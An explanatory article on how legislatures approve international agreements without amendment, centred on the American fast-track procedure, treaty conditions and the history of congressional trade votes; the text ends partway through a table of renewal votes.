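# Approving International Technology Agreements by Up-or-Down Vote Without Amendment

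## How does a country become bound by an agreement, and where do legislators vote?

In an up-or-down vote, legislators approve or reject a text with no amendments allowed. Some legislatures vote on international agreements this way. The best-known case is the American "fast track," a procedure that Congress created in 1974 to guarantee trade agreements a timely vote without amendment. Congress opened it to particular agreements through time-limited laws, known since 2002 as Trade Promotion Authority. The latest of those laws expired in 2021.

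Agreements on subjects other than trade can also need a legislature's approval. Suppose thirty governments sign an agreement that limits a technology, for example by capping the number of calculations a company may use to train an AI model. A legislator in one of those countries thinks the cap is too high and wants an exemption for defense research. Whether the legislature may change the text, and what else it can change if it may not, depends on how close the agreement is to binding the country and which document the legislators are considering.

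### From negotiation to entry into force

Governments, rather than legislatures, negotiate and sign international agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) describes the standard American process, in which an executive branch official negotiates the terms and signs the finished text. Signature fixes the wording but usually does not bind the country. The United States may sign an agreement long before it takes effect, and some agreements that presidents sign never take effect.

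Legislative approval comes next, where national law requires it. For an American treaty, the Senate gives that approval, and it has no deadline. The president submits the treaty, which goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can endorse it, oppose it, pass it on without a recommendation or take no action. Unlike a bill, which expires when a two-year Congress ends, a treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

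Ratification is the act by which a state tells its partners that it is bound, and the executive performs it. In the United States, the Senate consents to a treaty, though newspapers often write that it "ratified" one. Even then, the president may decline to go ahead. A president who goes ahead signs an instrument of ratification, which the United States exchanges with its partner or deposits with the body the treaty names.

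Some agreements also require the legislature to change domestic law, because a promise between governments does not by itself set a penalty for a company that breaks it. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) notes that most international instruments need no new statute in the United States, because agencies can carry them out under powers they already hold.

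The last step is entry into force, when the obligations begin. Treaties with many parties usually set a condition for it. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, opened for signature on September 16, 1987. It was to take effect on January 1, 1989, provided that at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. The United States ratified it on April 21, 1988, according to the British foreign ministry's edition of the treaty, FCDO (1990), but the agreement did not bind anyone for another eight months.

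### Why one legislature's amendment reopens the bargain

Other governments have already signed an agreement's text by the time legislators see it, so a legislature that changes the text approves something those governments never agreed to. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the Senate amends a treaty's text, the president must get the other parties' approval before ratifying the new version. Those parties may refuse or ask for something in return.

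At the turn of the twentieth century, the United States negotiated a treaty with Britain on a canal across Central America. The Senate approved it on December 20, 1900, with a revision guaranteeing the American right to defend the canal zone. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hay Pauncefote Treaty*, British officials would not accept the changes. The two sides reached a new text on November 18, 1901, and the Senate approved it four weeks later. Senators had also offered amendments to the second text, and the U.S. Senate's *Interoceanic Canal* (1902) reproduces them with the votes on them.

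The amendment delayed agreement by most of a year, but the second treaty let the United States fortify the canal, so the senators who held out got much of what they wanted. That treaty had only one other party, though. In an agreement with thirty parties, a change by one legislature needs the consent of twenty-nine other governments, several of which may have to return to their own legislatures, whose members have their own objections. The Senate has mostly amended the text of treaties with a single partner, and the Congressional Research Service considers such amendments unlikely to succeed in larger treaties because it is difficult to reconvene the talks.

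The Senate considers a treaty in two stages. Senators first work on the text itself and may propose changes to any part of it. They then take up a resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate gives its consent. From then on, they can amend the treaty's text only by unanimous consent, according to *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's procedural manual published by the Government Publishing Office. They can still attach conditions to the resolution.

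A simple majority of senators can adopt an amendment at either stage, but the final vote requires two-thirds of those present. With all 100 senators present, 51 could make a change that requires the president to renegotiate, while 67 would have to consent to the treaty. Opponents can prolong debate on an amendment, as they can on a bill. In practice, the Senate frequently agrees to skip the first stage. Woolf (2015) found in *Arms Control Ratification* that senators had not amended the text of any arms control treaty since the Second World War.

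### Text, conditions and implementing bill

"Amending an agreement" can mean changing any of three documents, and much of the argument over up-or-down votes comes from running them together.

A legislator who moves to lower the agreed number in the imagined cap on AI training is amending the text, with the consequences just described.

A legislator who wants an exemption for defense research can propose a condition on approval instead of an amendment to the text. The strongest kind is a reservation, a formal statement that the state does not accept some of the treaty's terms. When the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, for example, it reserved a right to use them where doing so would reduce civilian casualties. An understanding is milder and records how the country interprets a term. The Senate attached one to a convention on nuclear terrorism, stating that "armed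 conflict" does not cover riots and isolated acts of violence. A declaration expresses a view or a policy. The Senate has attached conditions since 1795, when it consented to the Jay Treaty with Britain only if the parties suspended an article on trade with the West Indies. Other governments found the practice strange at the time, but many have since adopted it.

The Senate's understanding of a treaty can affect how American courts apply it. In cases under the Convention against Torture, for example, courts apply the Senate's understanding of "torture" even where other countries read the word differently. But only a reservation changes what the country owes its partners. Other governments can treat a "declaration" as a reservation if it has the effect of removing an obligation.

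Each of those governments can respond separately. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has not ratified but largely accepts as a statement of customary law, a state may accept a reservation, object to it or keep silent, and a year of silence counts as acceptance. If a state accepts, the reservation modifies the treaty between that state and the reserving state. If it objects, the treaty normally still applies between the two, but without the provisions that the reservation concerns. One reservation to a treaty with thirty parties can therefore make the terms vary across the reserving state's relationships with the other twenty-nine.

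This works tolerably for a clause on settling disputes in an international court, which states often decline. It works badly for a shared limit, where each government holds back because the rest do. If one party exempts its defense laboratories from the cap, the twenty-nine others face the result whether or not they objected. The Vienna Convention has a stricter rule for treaties that make sense only if everyone performs the whole of them: all parties must accept the reservation before it has any effect. It also allows negotiators to forbid reservations outright, and they have done so for some agreements on dangerous substances:

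- The Chemical Weapons Convention permits no reservations to its articles, and none to its annexes that are incompatible with its object and purpose, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII* shows.
- The Montreal Protocol permits none at all, under Article 18.

Such a clause still leaves a legislature room to act. The Senate attached nearly 30 conditions to its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, many of them requiring reports and certifications from the president. According to Woolf, the conditions changed no obligations under the convention and applied only to American programs and policies. In 2010 the Senate attached 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations to its consent to the New START arms treaty with Russia, again without changing the text. Legislators who cannot amend an agreement can evidently still obtain many commitments from their own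 government in return for approving it.

A legislator might accept the cap and the absence of exemptions but try to amend the implementing bill, proposing a smaller fine for companies that exceed the limit or a different agency to enforce it. Such an amendment requires nothing of the other parties, and it does no harm where the agreement leaves these choices to each country. But amendments could weaken the bill so much that the country breaches the agreement, even though the agreement's text is unchanged. American fast track addresses this by putting approval of the agreement and the changes to domestic law into a single bill, which Congress cannot amend.

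### The four American forms

The United States can enter into a commitment in four main ways, and legislators have a different part in each.

| Form | Who approves it | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, after which the president may ratify | The United States, under international law |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, through an ordinary law passed before or after the negotiation | The United States, under international law |
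| Sole executive agreement | The president, on the president's own constitutional authority | The United States, under international law |
| Non-binding instrument | The president or an executive agency | Nobody in law; the commitment is political |

Other governments regard the first three as treaties, and the differences among them matter only inside the American system, according to a draft restatement of foreign relations law on The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog. Presidents also conclude some executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty. Whether a president may freely choose one form over another is a contested constitutional question, and Congress and the executive have mostly settled it between themselves, without the courts.

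Congressional-executive agreements are nearly as old as the Constitution. In 1792 Congress authorized the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign postal services, and the first was made that year. In such cases, legislators vote before a text exists on what kind of agreement the executive may make, and they may never vote on the agreement itself. Congress can also wait for a signed text and then pass a law approving it, as it did in 2023 for a trade agreement with Taiwan. Other statutes combine the two methods, or require the executive to submit a proposed agreement and wait. Depending on the statute, the agreement then takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, or only if Congress passes a law approving it.

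Congress does not vote on whether the country joins a sole executive agreement, which rests on the president's constitutional powers alone. The State Department has relied on only those powers for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the multilateral agreement establishing the Board of Peace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A president acting alone generally cannot change domestic law, so the executive would still need legislation from Congress for an agreement that depends on new penalties or regulatory powers.

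Non-binding instruments are quicker still. A government can usually withdraw from one immediately and faces no legal penalty for breaching it, though political pressure to comply can be considerable. The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI both went to Congress as non-binding instruments.

Legislators' role has shrunk as Article II treaties have become a smaller share of international agreements. In its first fifty years under the Constitution, the United States concluded 60 such treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, by the State Department's count, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties made up less than 6 percent of the total. These figures overstate how often presidents acted alone. A study of the years 1946 to 1972 found that 88.3 percent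 of agreements rested at least partly on a statute and 5.5 percent on executive authority only. Congress had usually given some approval, even if only in general terms and years earlier.

The decline has continued. Barack Obama sent the Senate 38 treaties in eight years, and senators approved 15 of them in that time, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. In August 2026, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaties* list included only three treaty documents numbered in the Congresses that had sat since January 2023. The newest, from January 2025, was a treaty with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases.

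Over roughly the same period, the United States made many agreements outside the treaty process. The State Department reported 311 binding agreements and significant non-binding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Of these, 88 were non-binding, as Hollis notes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026). The true number of non-binding instruments is much higher, because the reporting law exempts those made under military and intelligence authorities. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026) reports that the Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit. Nixon argues that Congress has accepted notification as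 a substitute for consent. Notification is also often late, and the State Department missed its deadline for 90 of the 311.

A guaranteed vote without amendments can give legislators more say, since many agreements would otherwise probably get no vote on the text at all. Up-or-down approval is common, but it means different things in different systems. The Senate's final vote on a treaty is a yes or no on a resolution to which a simple majority may already have added conditions. Under fast track, Congress can amend neither the agreement nor the implementing bill. In some other countries, legislators cannot change the agreed text but can still rewrite the law that puts it into effect.

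## How does the American fast-track procedure work?

Two laws together stop members of Congress from amending a trade agreement or the bill that implements it. Section 151 of the Trade Act of 1974 sets the rules for handling an implementing bill from introduction to final vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Agreements* notes that this section is permanent. A separate, time-limited law determines which agreements may use those rules and what the president must do first. The latest, the Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015, covered agreements signed before July 1, 2021, so new trade agreements currently cannot qualify for the Section 151 rules.

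Congress wrote Section 151 because its older method for tariff cuts did not suit agreements on nontariff barriers. From 1934, Congress had let presidents negotiate tariff cuts within preset limits and put them into effect by proclamation, without another vote. By the 1960s, negotiators were increasingly working on nontariff barriers, such as safety certification requirements and government purchasing rules. Agreements on these could require changes to American statutes, which Congress was unwilling to let presidents make alone. But members could amend an ordinary bill and so alter a deal that had taken years to negotiate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019). In 1974, Congress therefore kept its vote on these agreements but gave up its power to amend the bills that carried them out.

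### From introduction to final vote

Suppose the United States and another country agree to cut some tariffs and accept each other's safety certificates for medical devices, but American law does not yet let regulators accept foreign certificates. The president sends Congress the final text with a draft implementing bill that approves the agreement, lowers the tariffs and changes the law on certificates. The bill then follows the procedure in Section 151, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Bills implementing trade agreements on nontariff barriers and resolutions approving commercial agreements*.

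On the day the bill arrives, the majority leader of each chamber must introduce it on behalf of both party leaders, unless the two leaders choose other members to do so. They introduce it "by request," a phrase members use when they do not necessarily support a bill. Section 151 contains no remedy if a leader refuses, but the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* (2016) treats introduction as mandatory.

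The bill then goes to the House Committee on Ways and Means and the Senate Committee on Finance, which handle taxes and trade, and sometimes to other committees. A committee may recommend the bill, oppose it or offer no view, but it may not change the text. Many ordinary bills fail because a committee never acts on them, but if a committee has not acted on a fast-track bill after 45 days of session, the bill automatically moves to the list of business ready for the floor.

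Each chamber must hold its final vote within the next 15 days of session. Any member of the House may move to take the bill up, so the Committee on Rules, an arm of the majority party's leadership, cannot keep it off the floor. Both chambers vote on that motion without debate. Debate on the bill is limited to 20 hours in each chamber, divided between supporters and opponents in the House and between the two party leaders in the Senate. Votes and quorum calls do not count towards the limit, so by one rule of thumb an hour of debate takes an hour and a half.

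No member may offer an amendment at any point. The presiding officer may not accept a request to lift this ban by unanimous consent, which is how the Senate normally sets its rules aside. Members also may not move to send the bill back to committee (to "recommit" it), because they often use that motion as another way to propose changes. The bill passes with a simple majority of those voting, so a 27–24 Senate vote would be enough if many senators were absent.

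The time limits count only days on which a chamber meets, including purely formal sessions. Trade agreements usually affect revenue because they change tariffs, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so the Senate normally waits for the House's bill. The House committee can take 45 days and the House floor 15. The Senate committee then has at least 15 days, and the Senate floor has another 15. The maximum is 90 session days, which would take eighteen weeks even if Congress met five days a week without a break. The count can carry over from the first year of a Congress to the second, but if the two-year Congress ends before the vote, the bill dies and the president has to submit it again.

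Congress has written expedited procedures into dozens of laws, but most apply to a short resolution that approves or rejects an executive proposal. Section 151 is one of the few covering bills that can rewrite statutes in detail, so its ban on amendments restricts legislators more than such bans do elsewhere.

### Why the Senate's limits matter most

Fast track changes less in the House than its reputation suggests. The House limits debate on almost everything, and it has long considered revenue bills under a "closed rule" that forbids amendments. It has seldom used the Section 151 procedure. Instead, it usually adopts a special rule for each implementing bill that allows far less than 20 hours of debate and also bans amendments. For the House, the statute mainly ensures that the bill can reach the floor.

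In the Senate, by contrast, ending debate normally takes unanimous consent or 60 votes. Opponents of an ordinary bill can filibuster the motion to take it up and then the bill itself, so 41 senators can stop a measure that the other 59 support. Section 151 prevents both filibusters by barring debate on the motion and limiting debate on the bill to 20 hours. In a full Senate, an agreement needs 67 votes as an Article II treaty and, in practice, 60 as an ordinary bill, but only a simple majority under fast track. The Senate has generally relied on the statutory procedure for this reason, though senators have often agreed unanimously to shorten the debate.

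The ban on amendments also keeps the House and Senate from passing different versions of the bill. When that happens with an ordinary bill, they must agree on one text before it can go to the president, and Congress has never found a way to make them do so by a deadline. One successful amendment in either chamber could therefore defeat the timetable. Under Section 151, the leaders introduce the same text in both chambers, nobody may change it, and the Senate takes its final vote on the House's bill. The president can sign the bill as soon as the Senate passes it.

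A bill introduced in the Congress of 1997–98 would instead have let legislators amend the president's bill, with the original as a fallback. If the chambers passed different versions and their negotiators missed a deadline, any member could have brought back the original text for a quick vote without amendments. The proposal never reached the floor.

### What the president must do first

The Senate Finance Committee called fast track "a compact between Congress and the Administration" in a 2020 report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Congress promises a vote without amendment, and the administration promises to consult Congress closely and pursue the goals Congress has set. The 2015 act, which passed the House by 218 votes to 208 and the Senate by 60 to 38, sets out the administration's obligations.

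The act lists 13 "overall" negotiating objectives, such as reducing barriers to trade, and 21 "principal" ones on subjects that include agriculture, labor rights, intellectual property and digital trade. According to the U.S. Code's *Trade agreements authority*, an agreement qualifies if it "makes progress" in meeting the objectives that apply, even if it does not achieve them, and Congress judges whether it has made that progress.

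The act also sets a sequence of notices and reports, most of them in the U.S. Code sections on consultation and *Implementation of trade agreements*. Suppose a president had used the act for the medical-device agreement, with talks opening on June 4, 2018, and signature on June 3, 2019. The table gives the last permissible date for each step before the bill's submission. The president chooses when to submit the bill.

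| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, 2018 | The president notifies Congress of the planned talks and their objectives | 90 days before talks |
| May 5, 2018 | The president publishes a detailed summary of the objectives online | 30 days before talks |
| June 4, 2018 | Talks open | |
| December 5, 2018 | The president reports to Ways and Means and Finance on proposals that could change American laws against dumped or subsidized imports | 180 days before signing |
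| March 5, 2019 | The president notifies Congress of the plan to sign and sends the details to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency | 90 days before signing |
| April 4, 2019 | The president publishes the text online, and the outside advisory committee on trade policy reports on it | 60 days before signing; 30 days after the notice |
| June 3, 2019 | The president signs | |
| August 2, 2019 | The president sends Congress a description of the laws that would have to change | 60 days after signing |
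| September 16, 2019 | The commission reports on the likely economic effects | 105 days after signing |
| September 16, 2019 | The president sends Congress the final legal text and a draft statement of planned administrative action | 30 days before the bill |
| October 16, 2019 | The president submits the implementing bill, and the leaders introduce it | No deadline |
| Into 2020 | Both chambers vote | Within 90 days of session |

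At least nine months pass between the first notice and the signature, because the report on import laws covers proposals that negotiators have already raised and must come 180 days before signing. The public sees the text two months before signing, when negotiators can still change it without reopening a signed deal. The commission receives the details 90 days before signing, but its economic analysis may not appear until three and a half months after signing, when the text is already fixed. The bill can be submitted without waiting for that analysis.

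In practice the later stages can take much longer. For the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement, the Trump administration notified Congress in May 2017, opened talks that August and signed the agreement in November 2018. Congress did not pass the implementing bill until January 2020, after the three governments had amended the signed text, partly because of pressure from Congress.

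The US Trade Representative, who leads the negotiations, is supposed to consult Congress throughout this process. The Trade Representative must meet any member of Congress who asks, provide access to relevant documents, including classified ones, and keep the Ways and Means and Finance committees closely informed. Each chamber also has an advisory group of committee leaders and other members, whom the Trade Representative accredits as advisers to the American delegation. Whether this gives them real influence over the result is disputed.

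The bill must also meet conditions on its contents. It may approve the agreement and the president's statement of administrative action, and it may change the law only through provisions that are "strictly necessary or appropriate" to implement the agreement. This limit matters because legislators cannot strike anything out. A president could include the new rule on device certificates, but if the bill also contained an unrelated hospital subsidy, a member could object that the subsidy made the bill ineligible for fast track. The words "or appropriate" leave room for argument. In practice, the Ways and Means and Finance committees have the most influence over how the standard is interpreted, because they largely control the means of taking fast track away.

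Under the act, a side deal with a foreign government has no force in American law if the administration does not disclose it before the bill is introduced. The act also bars fast track for agreements with countries in the lowest tier of the annual report on human trafficking, unless the president certifies that the country has taken concrete steps to improve. This rule has little to do with negotiating tariffs, but it gives legislators a say over which partners may benefit from the procedure.

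### The mock markup

The ban on amendments applies only once the president submits the bill. The act sets no deadline for submission, so the Ways and Means and Finance committees can work on a draft after the agreement is signed. When a committee "marks up" an ordinary bill, its members propose amendments, vote on them and send the result to the floor. In a mock markup, they do much the same with a draft implementing bill, often with administration officials taking part, and send the result to the president as a recommendation.

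Committees have often adopted amendments at these sessions. In the invented case, a member might propose letting a manufacturer appeal when regulators reject its foreign certificate. The committee would discuss whether an appeal process was necessary or appropriate to implement the agreement, then vote. The other country would have no reason to object so long as the appeals met the agreement's terms. However, keeping a tariff that the agreement abolishes would breach the deal unless the president renegotiated it.

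The practice began with the bill to implement the Tokyo Round, multilateral trade talks that ended in 1979. It appears in neither the 1974 act nor the 2015 act. In the early years, the committees usually followed their separate sessions with a "mock conference" to produce a single proposal. More recently, each has sent its own version to the president and left the administration to reconcile them.

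The president does not have to accept the changes that committees recommend in a mock markup. Ways and Means wrote in 2015 that it expected the administration to make no changes beyond those the committees recommended, and the committees can propose withdrawing fast track if it does. The Congressional Research Service found that the committees' own past reports described mock markups as a universal practice up to 2016. For the next agreement, USMCA, Congress held no mock markup and did not receive the revised text before the bill was introduced, according to the Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). Mock markups are members' main opportunity to amend an implementing bill, but they are a custom that administrations and committees can skip when they have settled their differences in some other way.

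### How Congress can withdraw fast track

Under the 2015 act, Congress can remove fast-track treatment from a particular agreement. The implementing bill could still pass, but only under ordinary rules, which allow amendments and filibusters.

One instrument is the procedural disapproval resolution, which declares that the president failed to notify or consult Congress as the act requires. Signing an agreement that does not make progress on the negotiating objectives counts as such a failure, so members can use the resolution to object to the substance of a deal as well as the conduct of the talks. Both chambers must adopt a resolution by simple majority within 60 days of each other, and debate is limited to 20 hours.

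A procedural disapproval resolution is hard to bring to a vote. A chamber can consider one only if its trade committee, and in the House also the Committee on Rules, sends it to the floor. An implementing bill leaves committee automatically if the committee doesn't act on it, but the resolution does not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003), which examined similar provisions in two bills from the 1990s, the committees very likely left this gap deliberately, to keep a veto. As of 2016, Congress had never used a procedural disapproval resolution.

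A committee can use one objection to an agreement to protect it from another. The president must report on import laws 180 days before signing, and members can then propose a resolution stating that the changes under discussion conflict with the negotiating objectives. Adopting this resolution does not affect fast track. But once a committee has sent it to the floor, that chamber apparently can no longer use the expedited rules for a procedural disapproval of the same agreement.

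After senators complained that they had no practical way to act alone, the 2015 act added the consultation and compliance resolution, which removes fast track in one chamber only. If the Finance Committee meets on an implementing bill and does not recommend it, the committee must send such a resolution to the floor. A majority of senators can adopt the resolution, but opponents can filibuster it, and it returns to the committee if the first attempt to end debate on taking it up falls short of 60 votes. Forty-one senators can therefore keep in place the rules that protect an agreement from a filibuster. The House version is available only when Ways and Means sends the bill to the floor without a favorable recommendation, and it has no special right to a vote.

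A majority of the House can switch off fast track with a special rule, because the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules. The House did this in 2008, two days after President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia. Section 151 recognizes the right of either house to change the procedure "at any time." The Congressional Research Service explains that writing such rules into a statute makes them no more binding on a chamber, and no more enforceable in court, than its other rules.

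The Senate has the same power but finds it harder to use. Opponents can filibuster a resolution to change the procedure, and a motion to suspend the rules needs a two-thirds vote, so in practice senators modify the procedure by unanimous consent. A foreign government relying on fast track is better protected in the Senate than in the House, where a bare majority can withdraw the promise of an up-or-down vote within days.

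The timetable also depends on members' cooperation. If a chamber votes down every motion to take up the implementing bill, or nobody makes one, it is unclear whether or how the chamber could enforce the 15-day limit. The Congressional Research Service has therefore questioned whether any statute can guarantee a vote, though it noted that Congress eventually approved every agreement that presidents submitted under these laws.

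### A vote rather than a power to negotiate

Presidents already have the constitutional authority to negotiate with other countries, so Trade Promotion Authority does not give them that power, despite its name. They cannot change American statutes alone or assure a partner that Congress will vote on the agreed text, and fast track provides that assurance. A president who ignores the 2015 act's requirements can still sign an agreement and ask Congress to approve it by an ordinary bill, but gives up the protected vote. This is a considerable loss, since Congress used fast track to consider all but one of the 17 trade agreements it approved after 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*.

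The 2015 act delegated one real power to the president, carried over from the 1934 method. The president could make limited tariff changes by proclamation but could not, for example, cut a tariff of more than 5 percent by more than half. Anything beyond those limits needed an implementing bill.

The act expired in 2021, and no administration since has formally asked Congress to replace it. *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (LeClercq, 2026) argues that Congress gave up its main say in trade negotiations by letting the authority lapse. LeClercq, a former official at the Office of the US Trade Representative, points out that Congress had tied its up-or-down vote to its own objectives, including enforceable labor and environmental standards. The loss is greatest for deals that require no change in American law, such as the digital trade agreement with Japan that took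 effect in 2020 without an act of Congress. When a deal does need new legislation, members still vote on that legislation and can now also amend it.

That right may matter for USMCA. At the first of the agreement's regular joint reviews, in July 2026, the United States declined to renew it in its current form. The agreement remains in force but will expire in 2036 unless the parties extend it, and American and Mexican negotiators are discussing changes. Any revision that alters American law will need an implementing bill. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) noted in a September update that, with no fast-track law in place, Congress would also have to decide what procedure to use when voting on such a bill.

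## What happened to the trade agreements that Congress could not amend?

Congress created fast track after it had refused to carry out part of a deal American negotiators had concluded. The Kennedy Round, multilateral trade talks that ended in 1967, mostly produced tariff cuts, which President Lyndon Johnson could make under his existing powers. But negotiators also reached two agreements on nontariff barriers. One would have ended the "American Selling Price," a method of valuing some imports at the price of comparable American goods. The other would have changed American rules against dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*, Congress had passed a resolution in 1966 instructing the administration not to negotiate such commitments. Johnson ignored it, and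 Congress declined to make the changes.

The president's power to cut tariffs by agreement expired that July, and Congress did not renew it for seven years. By then the Nixon administration wanted to join a new set of talks, the Tokyo Round. In 1974 the Senate Finance Committee reported that trading partners would not negotiate without some assurance that Congress would consider the results "within a definite time-frame." Some members also feared that ordinary debate and amendment would bring back the industry lobbying that Congress had delegated its tariff powers to avoid. The 1974 act passed the House 323 to 36 and the Senate 72 to 4.

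The Tokyo Round agreements covered customs rules and antidumping procedures, the two areas where Congress had resisted agreements a decade earlier, as well as product standards and government purchasing. In July 1979 the House approved the implementing bill by 395 to 7 and the Senate by 90 to 4. Fast track does not fully explain this change, because this time Congress had authorized the talks in advance and its committees had helped write the bill.

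### The votes

Since then Congress has approved 17 more agreements. Sixteen are free trade agreements, which remove tariffs on substantially all trade between the parties, and the other is the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization. All went through fast track except the agreement with Jordan, which President Bill Clinton's administration signed in 2000, when no fast-track law was in force. Both chambers passed its implementing bill by voice vote the next year. The table shows some of the votes that the Congressional Research Service has compiled. CAFTA-DR is the agreement with the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries.

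| Agreement | Signed | House | Senate | Congress finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | April 1985 | 422–0 | Voice vote | May 1985 |
| Canada | January 1988 | 366–40 | 83–9 | September 1988 |
| NAFTA | December 1992 | 234–200 | 61–38 | November 1993 |
| Uruguay Round | April 1994 | 288–146 | 76–24 | December 1994 |
| Australia | May 2004 | 314–109 | 80–16 | July 2004 |
| CAFTA-DR | May and August 2004 | 217–215 | 55–45 | July 2005 |
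| Oman | January 2006 | 221–205 | 62–32 | September 2006 |
| Colombia | November 2006 | 262–167 | 66–33 | October 2011 |
| South Korea | June 2007 | 278–151 | 83–15 | October 2011 |
| USMCA | November 2018 | 385–41 | 89–10 | January 2020 |

Of the 16 fast-track agreements, only CAFTA-DR received fewer than the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Three (NAFTA, CAFTA-DR and Oman) fell short of the two-thirds majority that an Article II treaty requires. Oman missed it by one vote, and Colombia reached it exactly. If senators had voted the same way under other rules, the treaty process would have stopped three agreements, and a filibuster could have stopped one.

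These figures make fast track look less necessary than its supporters suggest, but a wide margin on the final vote does not mean that the bill would have passed unamended without it. The Congressional Research Service notes the argument that an agreement with broad support will usually find 60 senators anyway, and that the House can write its own rule against amendments. In the Senate, however, a simple majority can adopt an amendment even to a bill that 80 senators support. For example, the Senate Finance Committee unanimously backed an amendment to the draft Oman bill, but the Bush administration left it out, arguing that the 2002 fast-track law allowed only provisions "necessary or appropriate" to implement the agreement. Under ordinary rules, the committee could have put the amendment in the bill itself.

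Of these agreements, CAFTA-DR came closest to defeat in the House. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. Much of the dispute was about labor rights. The 2002 law had not required enforceable minimum labor standards in trade agreements, and the administration had negotiated CAFTA-DR on that basis. To win enough votes, the administration made concessions to sugar, textile and labor interests.

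### The agreement that never reached Congress

No president has lost a vote on an agreement submitted under fast track, but presidents choose what to submit and when. Because there is no deadline for submission, a president who expects to lose can wait or give up, and neither counts as a lost vote.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership was the largest of these agreements that a president signed but never submitted to Congress. The United States and eleven other Asia-Pacific countries signed it on February 4, 2016, seven months after Congress had passed a fast-track law partly to cover it. President Barack Obama had most of a year to submit it for a guaranteed vote but left office without doing so. In January 2017 the new Trump administration notified the other signatories that the United States would not ratify it. The other eleven countries made limited changes to the text and signed a new agreement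 among themselves.

Eleven governments had finished bargaining with an American promise that Congress would not amend the agreement, but Congress never considered it. Nobody can say for certain that it would have lost. The fast-track law had passed the House with 218 votes, the smallest possible majority of a full House, so Obama had few supporters to spare.

### How members changed agreements they could not amend

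Members of Congress have often obtained changes to trade agreements before the vote. In May 1991 opponents of the NAFTA talks tried to block President George H. W. Bush's request for a two-year extension of fast track. They lost 192 to 231 in the House and 36 to 59 in the Senate. But the House also voted 329 to 85 for a resolution emphasizing Congress's power to suspend fast track if the administration failed to protect workers, industries and the environment. After signing NAFTA, the three governments negotiated side agreements on labor and the environment, which added obligations without changing the main text.

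More often, the executive has reopened the text itself. Many Democrats objected to the labor terms in the 2002 fast-track law and withheld support from agreements negotiated under it. On May 10, 2007, congressional leaders and the George W. Bush administration agreed to strengthen the commitments on labor and the environment and change those on intellectual property. The administration then wrote these changes into agreements it had already negotiated with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Congress approved the agreement with Peru seven months later, by 285 to 132 in the House and 77 to 18 in the Senate.

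Colombia waited much longer. The United States and Colombia had signed their agreement on November 22, 2006, and it received the same changes as Peru's. Within days of receiving the implementing bill in April 2008, the House voted 224 to 195 for a resolution suspending the bill's fast-track rules, and Congress took no further action on the bill before the session ended. The resolution let the House decide when to vote, which the 1974 act was supposed to prevent, but it did not reject the agreement or ask for any particular amendment.

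The Colombian agreement nevertheless remained eligible for fast track. The 2002 law had expired on July 1, 2007, but it covered any agreement signed before that date, no matter when the president submitted it. The Obama administration sent Congress a new bill in 2011, along with bills for Panama and South Korea, and both chambers passed all three on October 12. The Colombian agreement took effect on May 15, 2012, five and a half years after it was signed. According to the Congressional Research Service, members delayed these agreements partly to press the partner governments for policy changes outside the agreements.

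The South Korean text also changed after negotiations ended. Some critics argued that this broke the fast-track rules and that Congress could have denied the agreement an up-or-down vote without amendment. The same question could arise whenever an administration renegotiates to satisfy Congress, because the law's notice periods are designed for a text that is final when the president signs it.

USMCA went through the most extensive known revision of this kind under the 2015 law. Members of Congress wanted changes to several chapters of the signed text, and the Congressional Research Service writes that Congress "directed" the administration to renegotiate them. The House, where Democrats had a majority, approved the revised agreement by 385 to 41 on December 19, 2019. NAFTA had passed the House with 234 votes, and the changes to USMCA probably account for some of the difference. But to get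 those changes, Congress went without a mock markup or an advance look at the new text.

With the Colombia agreement and USMCA, members gained leverage because they could delay or defeat the whole agreement. This favors members who control a chamber's schedule or its majority. An individual member with a good amendment but no faction behind it has much less leverage than under ordinary rules, which usually let any senator recognized on the floor offer an amendment.

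### The fight over renewal

Because members of Congress could not amend trade agreements, they increasingly fought over the time-limited laws that set the negotiating objectives. The Congressional Research Service considers the vote to renew these laws one of the most critical trade votes Congress takes.

| Year | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 323–36 | 72–4 | First fast-track law |
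| 1979 | 395–7 | 90–4 | Renewed in the Tokyo Round bill |
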